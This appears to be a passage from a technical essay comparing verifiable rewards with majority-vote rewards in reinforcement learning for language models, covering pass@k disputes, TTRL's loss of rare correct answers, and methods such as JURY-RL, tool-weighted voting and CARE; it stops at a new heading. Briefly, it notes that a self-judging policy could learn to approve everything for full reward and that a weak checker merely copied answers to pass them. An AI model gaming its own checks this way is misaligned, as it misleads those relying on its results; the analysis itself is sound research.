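If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a problem correctly on each sample, it needs about 6,900 samples for an even chance of at least one correct answer. On a benchmark of 30 such problems, with 256 samples per problem, the model would solve fewer than one on average, and none 46% of the time. If training then raised the chance to 1 in 100, the model would solve about 28 on the same test. This would look like new ability, although training had only multiplied an existing probability by 100. A fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would look like an almost complete loss of ability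 for the same reason.

Lucky guesses can make pass@k overstate a model's ability. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%, so pass@k at large k doesn't measure reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are integers from 0 to 999, and uniform guessing has a pass@1,024 of 64%. Guessing rarely helps with programs, because they have to pass a set of tests.

There is also sampling error. Researchers usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

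1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When n equals k, the estimate for each problem is simply 1 or 0, depending on whether any sample was correct. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve, which matters most in this dispute, is therefore often its noisiest point.

### Where the starting model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

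The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark as k increased into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept 821 others for testing. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, at successive points in GRPO training.

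| Steps | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 and 67.2 | 10.2 and 69.1 | 34.5 and 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 and 66.3 | 25.1 and 68.3 | 74.4 and 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 and 65.3 | 27.1 and 66.6 | 75.4 and 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 and 64.3 | 28.3 and 63.9 | 76.3 and 95.4 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and barely changed pass@256. On MATH-500, the trained model was ahead by about five problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three finished slightly above the starting model's pass@256 on the new problems. The clear losses came between steps 150 and 450, when pass@256 on the new problems fell by 4.4 points while pass@1 rose by only 3.2. These results better support the claim that training adds little at large k than the claim that it always narrows what a model can solve.

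They listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of 51 programming problems, another starting model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19 of these and one that the starting model had missed. The AIME result is weak evidence of a real loss, because if chance decided which model missed each of the four problems that only one solved, the same model would miss all four one time in eight.

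Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's responses. These responses resembled the ones the starting model was already most likely to write. However, the comparison used only two AIME problems with 16 responses each, and it describes typical responses, while new ability might first appear in unusual ones.

Distillation, which trains one model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every value of k tested. So the test can detect a wider range of solutions when training supplies them from outside the model.

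Part of the narrowing comes from reduced variety in the trained model's responses. Its pass@k improved slightly when its sampling temperature was high enough to match the starting model's entropy, but the starting model still did better at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Drawing 32 responses per problem instead of eight helped a little.

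### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A starting model could catch up with the trained model at large k by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems the models solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them, while the trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that looked guessable. The starting model gave at least one sound solution to five of six remaining hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model did so for four of six.

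Wen, Liu and colleagues made the same check on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) and reached a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts a response as correct only if its answer and reasoning are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with verifiable rewards.

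The starting model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems are newer than the starting model's training data. The benefit was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems were all mathematics with integer answers.

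There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used an eight-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and reported separate results for accepting the reasoning if at least one verdict, a majority, or all of them were favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, that mostly raises the starting model's score, because that model more often reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning, and the true gap between the starting and trained models would be larger than reported. If the judge rejects sound solutions for being untidy, that mostly lowers the starting model's score, and the true gap would be smaller.

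Wen and colleagues also give a theory of why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let q be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

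If q = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the expected advantages are about +1.42 for correct reasoning and −0.16 for incorrect reasoning. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for a faulty verifier, with α − β in place of Youden's index J, because checking an answer is an imperfect way to check the reasoning behind it. The theory requires α to be larger than β. If a model's habitual mistakes happen to produce correct answers, training can reinforce the mistakes.

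In the theory, training amplifies sound reasoning that the model already produces. If the model never reasons soundly (q = 0), there is no sound reasoning to reward, and the formula gives no way for it to arise. A gap in CoT-pass@k between the trained and starting models at k = 1,024 is also compatible with amplification, because the starting model may reason soundly once in 10,000 attempts, which 1,024 samples would usually miss.

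One of their training results comes closer to a test of new ability. They called a training question hard if none of 64 samples from the starting model was correct. The average success rate on these questions rose during training. But a model that answers a question correctly 4.6% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting it wrong 64 times in a row, so the starting model may already have been able to answer many of the hard questions occasionally.

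### Longer and more varied training

ProRL (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", gives another reply to Yue and colleagues, arguing that the training they examined was too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also describe AceReason-Nemotron (2025), which reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024. Its advantage was especially persistent on recent programming problems, where guessing is difficult.

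In the Omni-MATH experiment, longer training lowered pass@256. The run used 128 problems per step, so 450 steps went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with the same number of steps on a steady supply of new problems from several subjects.

A verifier can't reward a solution that the model never samples, even with more training steps or more problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that this affects exactly the problems that most need a new kind of reasoning. A curriculum that starts with easier problems relies on transfer from those problems to harder ones to get around this.

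Yue and colleagues contrast this with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch and kept finding better strategies. They point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, and that it starts from pre-training, which makes sensible responses common enough to reward. Pre-training also keeps the model close to its original behavior, because most departures from that behavior produce nonsense, which earns no reward.

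Google DeepMind trains AlphaProof against a formal proof checker, which avoids the problem of lucky answers because a flawed proof doesn't pass. But the system still has to find a new proof before the checker can reward it. A high score alone also doesn't show whether training added ability or made existing ability more reliable. Testing that would require giving the untrained system the same number of attempts and the same kind of search.

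### New combinations of familiar skills

A solution can be new even if the model could already do every step in it. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, and the starting model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.02%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Judged by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability, although training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

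Several groups have tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing existing ones. Their test task is to predict the result of transforming a string. For instance, if g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, then g turns "ab" into "aabb" and f turns that into "bbaa". A model that can apply f and g separately still has to learn to apply one to the result of the other.

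*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen before. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. Pass@k would not show these differences because it measures only whether a model solved the problem.

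The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 69.39% of the chains, compared with 40.27% after training on the original, separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.38% and 58.49%. These gains are large, but models trained on the separate problems already solved many of the chains, so the results don't show that training made unsolvable problems solvable.

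*Select and Improve* (2026) tests more clearly where the ability to combine steps comes from. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, so that each part needs the result of the one before. Models first learned from worked examples, then underwent reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. If the worked examples included two-part chains, reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on longer chains. If they included only single calculations, it brought no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills. In this setting, reinforcement learning extended an existing ability to combine steps but didn't create one. The paper notes that its results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

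*OMEGA* (2025) reported a similar limit in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. On most problems that called for a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks. Results may therefore depend heavily on whether the training problems already require combining skills.

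Verifiable rewards can make a model solve longer or differently structured problems than it could before, especially when it has already learned to combine a few steps. The evidence that they teach an entirely new method is much weaker. These experiments used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show whether majority voting would teach the same combinations. It might, if voting makes the short steps more reliable. But on a long problem where wrong answers dominate, voting would reward one of them.

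### How voting loses correct answers

The most detailed evidence on self-consistency rewards comes from following individual problems through training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) does this for three models trained with TTRL. Over MATH-500 and AIME 2025 combined, 21.6% of problems became "degraded" and 0.7% were "learned", as mentioned earlier. Another 44.5% were reliably correct at the start and stayed that way. The table gives the MATH-500 results.

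| Model | Pass@1 before and after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The definitions make losses easier to find than gains. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 points, so the model may still solve it fairly often. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%, which excludes an increase from 20% to 100%. Lin and colleagues also measure initial accuracy over the first three checkpoints, by which time training may already have changed the model. These rules help explain how Qwen3-4B could gain 36 points while learning only 0.4% of the problems.

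The overall 21.6% figure also depends heavily on one model. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for about 78% of the degraded cases, and its reported results are inconsistent. Even if every problem started at the highest accuracy its category allows, the reported shares and average changes imply a final accuracy of at most about 31%, well below the reported 52.1%. The 52.1% may come from an earlier point in training. Unless this discrepancy is explained, Llama is weak evidence that a model can get worse on half its problems while pass@1 rises. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better evidence because it got worse on many more problems than it newly learned, while its pass@1 rose modestly.

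Lin and colleagues explain the losses in three phases. At first, the vote often switches between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Each time the wrong answer wins, training rewards it and lowers the probability of the correct one. Eventually the wrong answer wins every vote, and the correct answer becomes too rare to recover. Lin and colleagues call the early period, while the correct answer can still win, the extinction window.

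The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It can be tracked without reference answers. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. Problems that had degraded rarely recovered.

This explains how a correct minority disappears, but on most of the degraded problems the correct answer didn't start in the minority. At an accuracy of 50% or more, the correct answer wins nearly every vote over 64 samples, so training rewards it. Something else must first have reduced its lead, most likely updates from other problems. Updating the model separately for each problem may have contributed. Lin and colleagues used batches of eight problems and mini-batches of one, which suggests they did this. When He and colleagues did it, voting collapsed within 20 steps.

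Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to answers that a large minority of samples share, and often skips problems where one answer has come to dominate after competing with others. On MATH-500, it cut the share of problems on which Llama declined, even mildly, from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share Llama learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so TTRL-Guard mainly protects what the model could already do. It also can't protect rare answers, because an answer must appear in at least eight of 32 samples to earn the minority reward.

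Average accuracy can rise even when a model stops finding rare correct answers, because those answers contribute little to the average. Suppose training raises one problem from 55% to 100% correct and lowers four others from 10% to zero. The average rises because the 45-point gain exceeds the combined 40-point loss. Before training, however, 32 samples would have had a 97% chance of including a correct answer to any given one of those four problems.

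### Beating the original majority

TTRL's success seems to contradict this picture. On AMC, Zuo and colleagues' small Qwen model ended more than 20 points above the starting model's maj@16, so it did more than repeat its original majority answers. Wang and colleagues followed a similar model on AMC and found that training recovered the initial majority's correct solutions on some problems but lost them on others. The trained model may also have solved problems that the initial majority had missed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new successes come from reasoning shared between related problems.

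But exceeding maj@k is much easier than exceeding pass@k. Whenever the majority answer among k samples is correct, at least one sample is correct, so pass@k is never lower than maj@k and is often far higher. For example, a starting model might answer four problems correctly with probability 90%, 40%, 10% and zero, where the correct answer is the most common one on the first two problems but less common than a wrong answer on the third. Its average pass@1 is 35%, and as k grows, maj@k approaches 50% and pass@k approaches 75%. If updates from other problems make the correct answer the most common one on the third problem, and training then makes all three correct answers certain, pass@1 rises to 75%. The trained model beats the starting model's majority vote by 25 points without solving any problem that the starting model never solved.

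In tests by Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500 before any training. TTRL raised the same model's single-attempt accuracy to 80.5%. The evaluation settings differed, but the gap is large enough that amplification could account for the whole TTRL result. Wilson and colleagues saw some majority answers change from wrong to right on new problems, and those correct answers may also have started out in the minority.

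To show that voting adds ability, researchers would have to compare pass@k at large k before and after training, preferably with a check on the reasoning. The counts by Lin and colleagues can't replace this test, because a problem whose success rate falls from 60% to 5% is degraded by their definition even though at least one of 256 samples would still almost certainly solve it.

### What a vote does to a rare correct answer

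Both rewards mostly make existing ability more reliable. But when a rare correct answer appears in a group of sampled answers, a verifier reward makes that answer more likely, while a majority-vote reward makes it less likely if the majority is wrong.

The two rewards also differ when none of the model's samples are correct. The problem then contributes nothing to a verifier's update, but the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Since probabilities add up to 1, making that answer more likely makes the others less likely, including a correct answer the model didn't sample.

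Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 1% and a particular wrong answer with probability 40%. After three of the ideal training steps used earlier for the restaurant problem, with β = 1 and voting as the reward, the wrong answer rises to 93% and the correct answer falls to about 0.12%. Pass@1 on this problem drops by less than one percentage point, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 26%. Three steps with a verifier would instead raise the correct answer to 17%.

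A verifier also can't reward a correct answer that the model never samples during training. If the correct answer appears once in 10,000 samples, a training run that draws 16 samples per visit to the problem will see it about once in 625 visits, far more than most runs make. Until the answer appears, the verifier can't stop updates from other problems from making it rarer, which may be why pass@256 fell in the longer runs by Yue and colleagues. A verifier therefore helps most with answers that are too rare to win a vote but common enough to appear during training.

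Voting can't identify a rare correct answer when the model produces it, but it can help indirectly when training on other problems makes that answer more common.

Researchers can make these comparisons because they have both the starting and trained versions of open models and know which reward produced the change. The newest commercial models may solve harder problems than their predecessors, but their developers don't disclose full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from verifiable rewards, self-consistency rewards or some other part of the training.

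## Combining agreement with a few external checks

Checking every answer takes money or computation, while a vote uses only samples that training needs anyway. Several groups have kept the vote as the main signal and added outside information only where it might change the result. They add it after the vote, during the vote, or on a few selected problems.

### Proving the majority answer

*JURY-RL* uses the vote only to choose which answer to check. For each problem, it samples eight responses, takes the most frequent answer and tries to prove it correct in Lean. If the proof succeeds, the method gives the same rewards as ordinary voting. Each problem needs only one check, however many different answers the responses contain.

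The check uses three language models with 32 billion parameters each. The first translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, making up to eight attempts. The second compares the translations with the original problem and selects one. The third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof and stops when Lean accepts one. Because the translation can be wrong, the check has the precision of 84.5% mentioned earlier, and its recall on the training problems is 88.0%. At these rates, if 70 of 100 majority answers are right, the check accepts about 62 of the right answers and 11 of the 30 wrong ones. A 72-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly would accept 67 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones.

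When the search finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but too hard to translate or prove. The program then sets the majority answer aside and holds a second vote among the other responses. For each of these, let z be the share of the other non-majority responses that give the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z. If the majority has a share α of the group, the rewards are

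non-majority response: α(z − z̄) + cα²

majority response: −cα + cα²

The constant c sets the penalty for the majority and is 0.01 in the experiments. In the restaurant problem, where the wrong answer 96 wins the vote, a failed proof would produce these values.

| Final answer | Samples | z | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (wrong majority) | 4 | – | −0.002 | −0.05 |
| 108 (correct) | 3 | 0.4 | +0.055 | +1.19 |
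| 90 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.025 | −0.54 |
| 120 | 1 | 0 | −0.105 | −2.27 |

Ordinary voting would give the correct responses an advantage of −0.82, so the fallback helps here. But it mostly promotes the runner-up and hardly penalises the majority answer. If 120 were the correct answer, 120 would lose the most probability. If 96 were correct but Lean couldn't prove it, training would promote the wrong answer 108. When the non-majority answers all differ, the second vote has no winner. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every advantage is then the negative of what majority voting would give, whatever the value of c.

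The experiments trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average percentage scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
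| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise second vote | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Answers from a 72-billion-parameter model | 35.13 | 32.00 | 41.82 |
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The full method roughly matches training with reference answers on all three models. However, the third row makes it hard to tell how much the proofs contributed. That variant rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, so by the paper's formula its reward is the same as plain voting's. Yet their scores differ by 4.4 points on one Qwen model and 7.3 on the other. *JURY-RL* attributes the difference to the reinforcement of unproven majorities, but plain voting reinforces them too. A more likely explanation is that runs with the same reward can differ this much, perhaps because they collapse at different times. The full method leads voting by only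 0.9 to 2.8 points, so measuring its advantage reliably would take repeated runs.

The method needs no human answers, but its three large models supply knowledge that the policy may lack. Training the two smaller policies on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model worked about as well as this method.

The proofs also slow training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a training step took about 100 seconds, and checking 128 new answers added about 200 more. Later steps are faster because the program stores its results and the policy repeats many of its answers. Harder problems are also harder to translate. The first model produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. When a translation fails, the problem goes to the fallback, so training on hard problems relies more on the second vote.

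### Weighting votes by running code

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a check to weight the votes. A small language model reads the problem and one response, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response counts as more than one vote, usually five. The rest of the procedure is the same as in TTRL.

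In the restaurant problem, one verified response ending in 108 would give 108 seven votes against four for 96, making the label correct. If one of the responses ending in 96 also passed verification, 96 would win again with eight votes.

Weighted voting did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain, the largest of the three, is about one and a half problems out of 30.

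The check helped even though most of the responses it passed were wrong. Its precision was only 39.4%, 38.2% and 25.0% on responses from three policies, partly because most of the responses it checked were wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 21% of all responses were correct. The check passed 51.5% of the correct responses and about 21% of the wrong ones, so its Youden's index J was about 0.3. A response that passed was therefore nearly twice as likely to be correct as an average one.

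With a weight of five, a correct response would get 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one 1.8. If the check were equally reliable on every problem, a correct answer could then win with 60% as many responses as the leading wrong answer.

Liao and colleagues found that discarding unverified responses made the results worse, although the same calculation predicts that it should work even better, since the correct answer would need only 41% as many responses as a wrong answer to win. They attribute this to the check's errors, which do more damage when they remove a response. Suppose 30 of 64 responses are correct but none passes, because the solution is hard to turn into code. Five others share a wrong answer, and two of them pass. If the program discards the unverified responses, the wrong answer becomes the label. If it only gives verified responses more weight, the correct answer wins by 30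 votes to 13. Discarding also leaves only about 18 of 64 responses to vote, so chance has more influence on the result.

The policy can sometimes write the checking programs itself, without a second model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 16.9% accuracy on AIME 2024 this way, compared with 17.1% when a separate model wrote the programs and 13.3% with plain voting. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 39.8%, 40.0% and 36.4%. For these two policies, running the code provided enough outside information to produce most of the gain over plain voting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept much less of the gain when it wrote its own programs, reaching 16.7%.

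A very weak checker made results worse. With a half-billion-parameter checker, a policy of the same size averaged 14.3%, compared with 15.7% under plain voting. The checker often copied the response's answer into the program and printed it, so the check confirmed the answer whether or not it was correct.

A more reliable check had a much larger effect on logic puzzles in which the task is to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The checker translated the solution into logical constraints and ran them through a constraint solver. A small Qwen model started at 52.1% accuracy. Plain voting lowered this to 48.6%, while weighted voting raised it to 78.5%.

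Checking all 64 responses in the AIME experiment increased generated tokens by 61% and running time by about a quarter. Weighted voting with 16 responses still scored 20.0%, using 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64. However, the comparison doesn't include plain voting with 16 responses, so part of the saving may come from plain voting not needing all 64.

### Choosing which problems to label

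Developers can also get reference answers for some problems and use votes for the rest. *When Self-Belief Misleads* uses reference answers for 20% of the problems at each training step. Two passes through DAPO-17k therefore require at most about 7,000 reference answers.

The formula for misdirection may explain why labelling a random 20% of problems barely helps. In a batch where 30% of majority answers are wrong, random labels correct only a fifth of the wrong answers, leaving 24% of the batch wrong. This reduces misdirection by about 11% if the errors are unaligned, or 20% if they are aligned. If every label went to a problem with a wrong majority answer, only 10% of the batch would remain wrong, and misdirection would fall by 42% or 67%, respectively.

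Even among wrong majorities, some labels are worth more than others. The paper combines the differences in advantage described earlier into one number per problem, the corrective advantage gap,

gap = √(sum over the group of (A_true − A_vote)²)

where A_true and A_vote are a response's advantages under the reference answer and under the vote, after division by the standard deviation. The table works out the gap for groups of 16.

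| Responses in the group | Gap | Effect of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority correct | 0 | none |
| All 16 give the same wrong answer | 0 | none, because no response differs from the rest |
| 8 share a wrong answer, the other 8 all give different wrong answers | 4.0 | removes the vote's update |
| 3 share a wrong answer, 1 is correct, the other 12 all differ | 6.0 | rewards the correct response |
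| 9 share a wrong answer, 1 is correct, the other 6 all differ | 6.4 | rewards the correct response |
| 15 share a wrong answer, 1 is correct | 8.0 | reverses every advantage |

A label is therefore most valuable when a large majority of responses give the same wrong answer and only one or a few are correct. If none are correct, the label can only cancel a bad update. When all 16 responses agree on the wrong answer, there is no update to cancel, and improving the policy would require something more informative, such as a worked solution.

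The program can't calculate the gap before it has the reference answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it. Two small neural networks use the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses, the share with a readable answer and the way the answers divide. At each step, CARE does the following:

1. The first network estimates the probability that the majority answer is correct.
2. Problems with the highest probabilities keep the vote as their label, and CARE multiplies their advantages by that probability.
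3. For the remaining problems, the second network predicts how many responses outside the majority are correct, which determines the expected gap.
4. CARE requests reference answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to the 20% limit.
5. It discards the rest for that step.

The new reference answers also train the two networks. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

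| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with a random 20% labelled | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, with labels for the 20% with the largest true gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Reference answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

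CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between voting and full labelling. Its training stayed stable, while runs with random labels collapsed. With 40% of the problems labelled, the smallest model matched the result of full labelling.

Good selection explains only part of this. The fourth row uses the true gaps, which requires looking up the answers in advance, yet CARE did better with predicted gaps. One important difference is that CARE discards doubtful problems, whereas the other method trains on their votes. All the competing methods improved when they trained on the labelled problems alone, without the votes. In another test, removing every wrong majority also stabilised training, even though no correct answers replaced them.

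CARE performed worse without the votes it kept, so those votes were still useful. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting tested kept votes on a quarter of the problems. With another 20% labelled, more than half of each batch would go unused. This may be acceptable when unlabelled problems are plentiful, although the program still has to generate responses to the problems it discards.

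### Answers that are easy to check

Some problems need no reference answer because anyone can check a proposed solution. In Countdown, for example, the player might have to reach 307 from the numbers 4, 6, 7 and 50. Finding 50 × 6 + 7 takes some search, but checking it only requires doing the arithmetic and confirming that it uses only the given numbers. Similarly, a closed form for an integral can be hard to find, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points.

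He et al. studied self-verification, in which a model judges its own answers, on Countdown. They report that the model kept improving without the collapse they had seen under intrinsic rewards. They classify self-verification as an external reward because checking an answer is easier than finding one.

Whether the reward is external depends on what determines it. If a program evaluates the expression, the reward is an ordinary verifiable reward, and continued improvement is unsurprising. If the policy judges the result itself, the reward is intrinsic, even though the arithmetic is simple. The policy's judgement may be very accurate at first, but training changes the parameters behind it, and a policy that learned to approve everything would earn the full reward. The easy arithmetic makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

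A model's judgement can also become less useful as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more plausible. Using more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

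This problem is easy to measure on Countdown, because a few lines of code can check every verdict the model gives. If the model's verdicts stay accurate throughout training, self-verification may be safe on tasks that are equally easy to check. The result wouldn't carry over to tasks where judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

### Problems that the model writes itself

Some systems generate their own problems, so they also need a source of correct answers. He and colleagues describe one such system, R-Zero, in which one model proposes problems and another solves them. The solver learns from majority votes. The proposer receives the most reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and loses reward for proposing repetitive problems.

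Absolute Zero generates programming tasks and gets the answers by running code. If a task asks what a program returns for a given input, running the program gives the answer, however hard the program is for the model to follow.

The difference should grow over the rounds. As R-Zero's solver improves, its proposer has to find harder problems to keep the solver's confidence near 50%. But a solver can be 50% confident because it is right half the time or because it makes the same mistake half the time, and the proposer gets the same reward either way. The labels are therefore likely to become less accurate as the problems get harder. R-Zero also keeps generating new problems, so it resembles training on a large, varied set, where pure voting often collapses.

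Running code gives the right output as reliably in the hundredth round as in the first, so Absolute Zero should avoid this decline. However, incomplete tests may accept wrong programs, and the tasks may become harder without becoming more useful. Absolute Zero is also limited to questions that a computer can answer by running a program, whereas a system based on votes can pose any problem whose answers it can compare.

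These predictions follow from how the two systems set their rewards. Testing them would require training the same starting model with each system and, after each round, checking a sample of the labels and measuring accuracy on problems that neither system wrote.

### Finding the problems that need a check

According to the corrective advantage gap, a check helps most on problems where most responses agree on a wrong answer and a few are correct. These problems are hard to find because, without a check, a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. Labelling the problems whose answers are most evenly split therefore tends to miss the worst cases. In the experiments with CARE, this method did no better than labelling random problems on two of the three models.

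The model's internal activations may contain information that answer counts miss. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpeCal* that two groups of responses with identical answer counts can come from very different reasoning. They represent each response by its average activations and measure how the responses in a group differ. The group's effective rank is 1 if all the differences lie along one direction, and 5 if they spread evenly over five. Their method gives the most weight to groups that vary substantially but have a moderate effective rank, on the theory that a very low rank indicates collapse and a very high one indicates unrelated lines of reasoning. Within a group, it also gives more weight to responses that resemble the others in their main directions of variation.

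With two 8-billion-parameter models, this method raised mathematics scores by an average of 2.7 points over the strongest methods without labels. Tang and colleagues prove that activations and answers together contain at least as much information about reliability as the answers alone, but the proof doesn't show that effective rank captures any extra information. They used effective rank to weight votes, not to decide which problems to check. A model that consistently makes the same mistake could also produce a group of responses with exactly the preferred pattern.

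A quick external check gives more direct evidence. If running code supports a different answer from the majority, the problem is a good candidate for checking with a reference answer or a proof. A majority answer that keeps changing, as in the extinction window, is another warning sign.

All of these methods can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. CARE obtains labels only for problems that its first network rates as doubtful. If that network rates a wrong majority answer as reliable, the problem keeps its wrong label and the network receives no correction. Developers could set aside part of the labelling budget for a random sample of the problems with the most confident majorities. This would correct few errors directly, but it would measure how often confident majorities are wrong and give the network examples of mistakes it would otherwise miss.

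## Using agreement where nobody can check the answer

Reference answers, proofs and test programs all depend on someone being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. People can't reliably do that for some of the tasks they most want to give language models, such as judging whether a long research argument is sound. He and colleagues note that many of these tasks also lack clear criteria for deciding when two responses agree, so voting doesn't suit them either. Some researchers have therefore proposed using consistency itself as supervision, counting a set of judgements as true if they fit together well enough.

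### Looking for truth in a model's internal states

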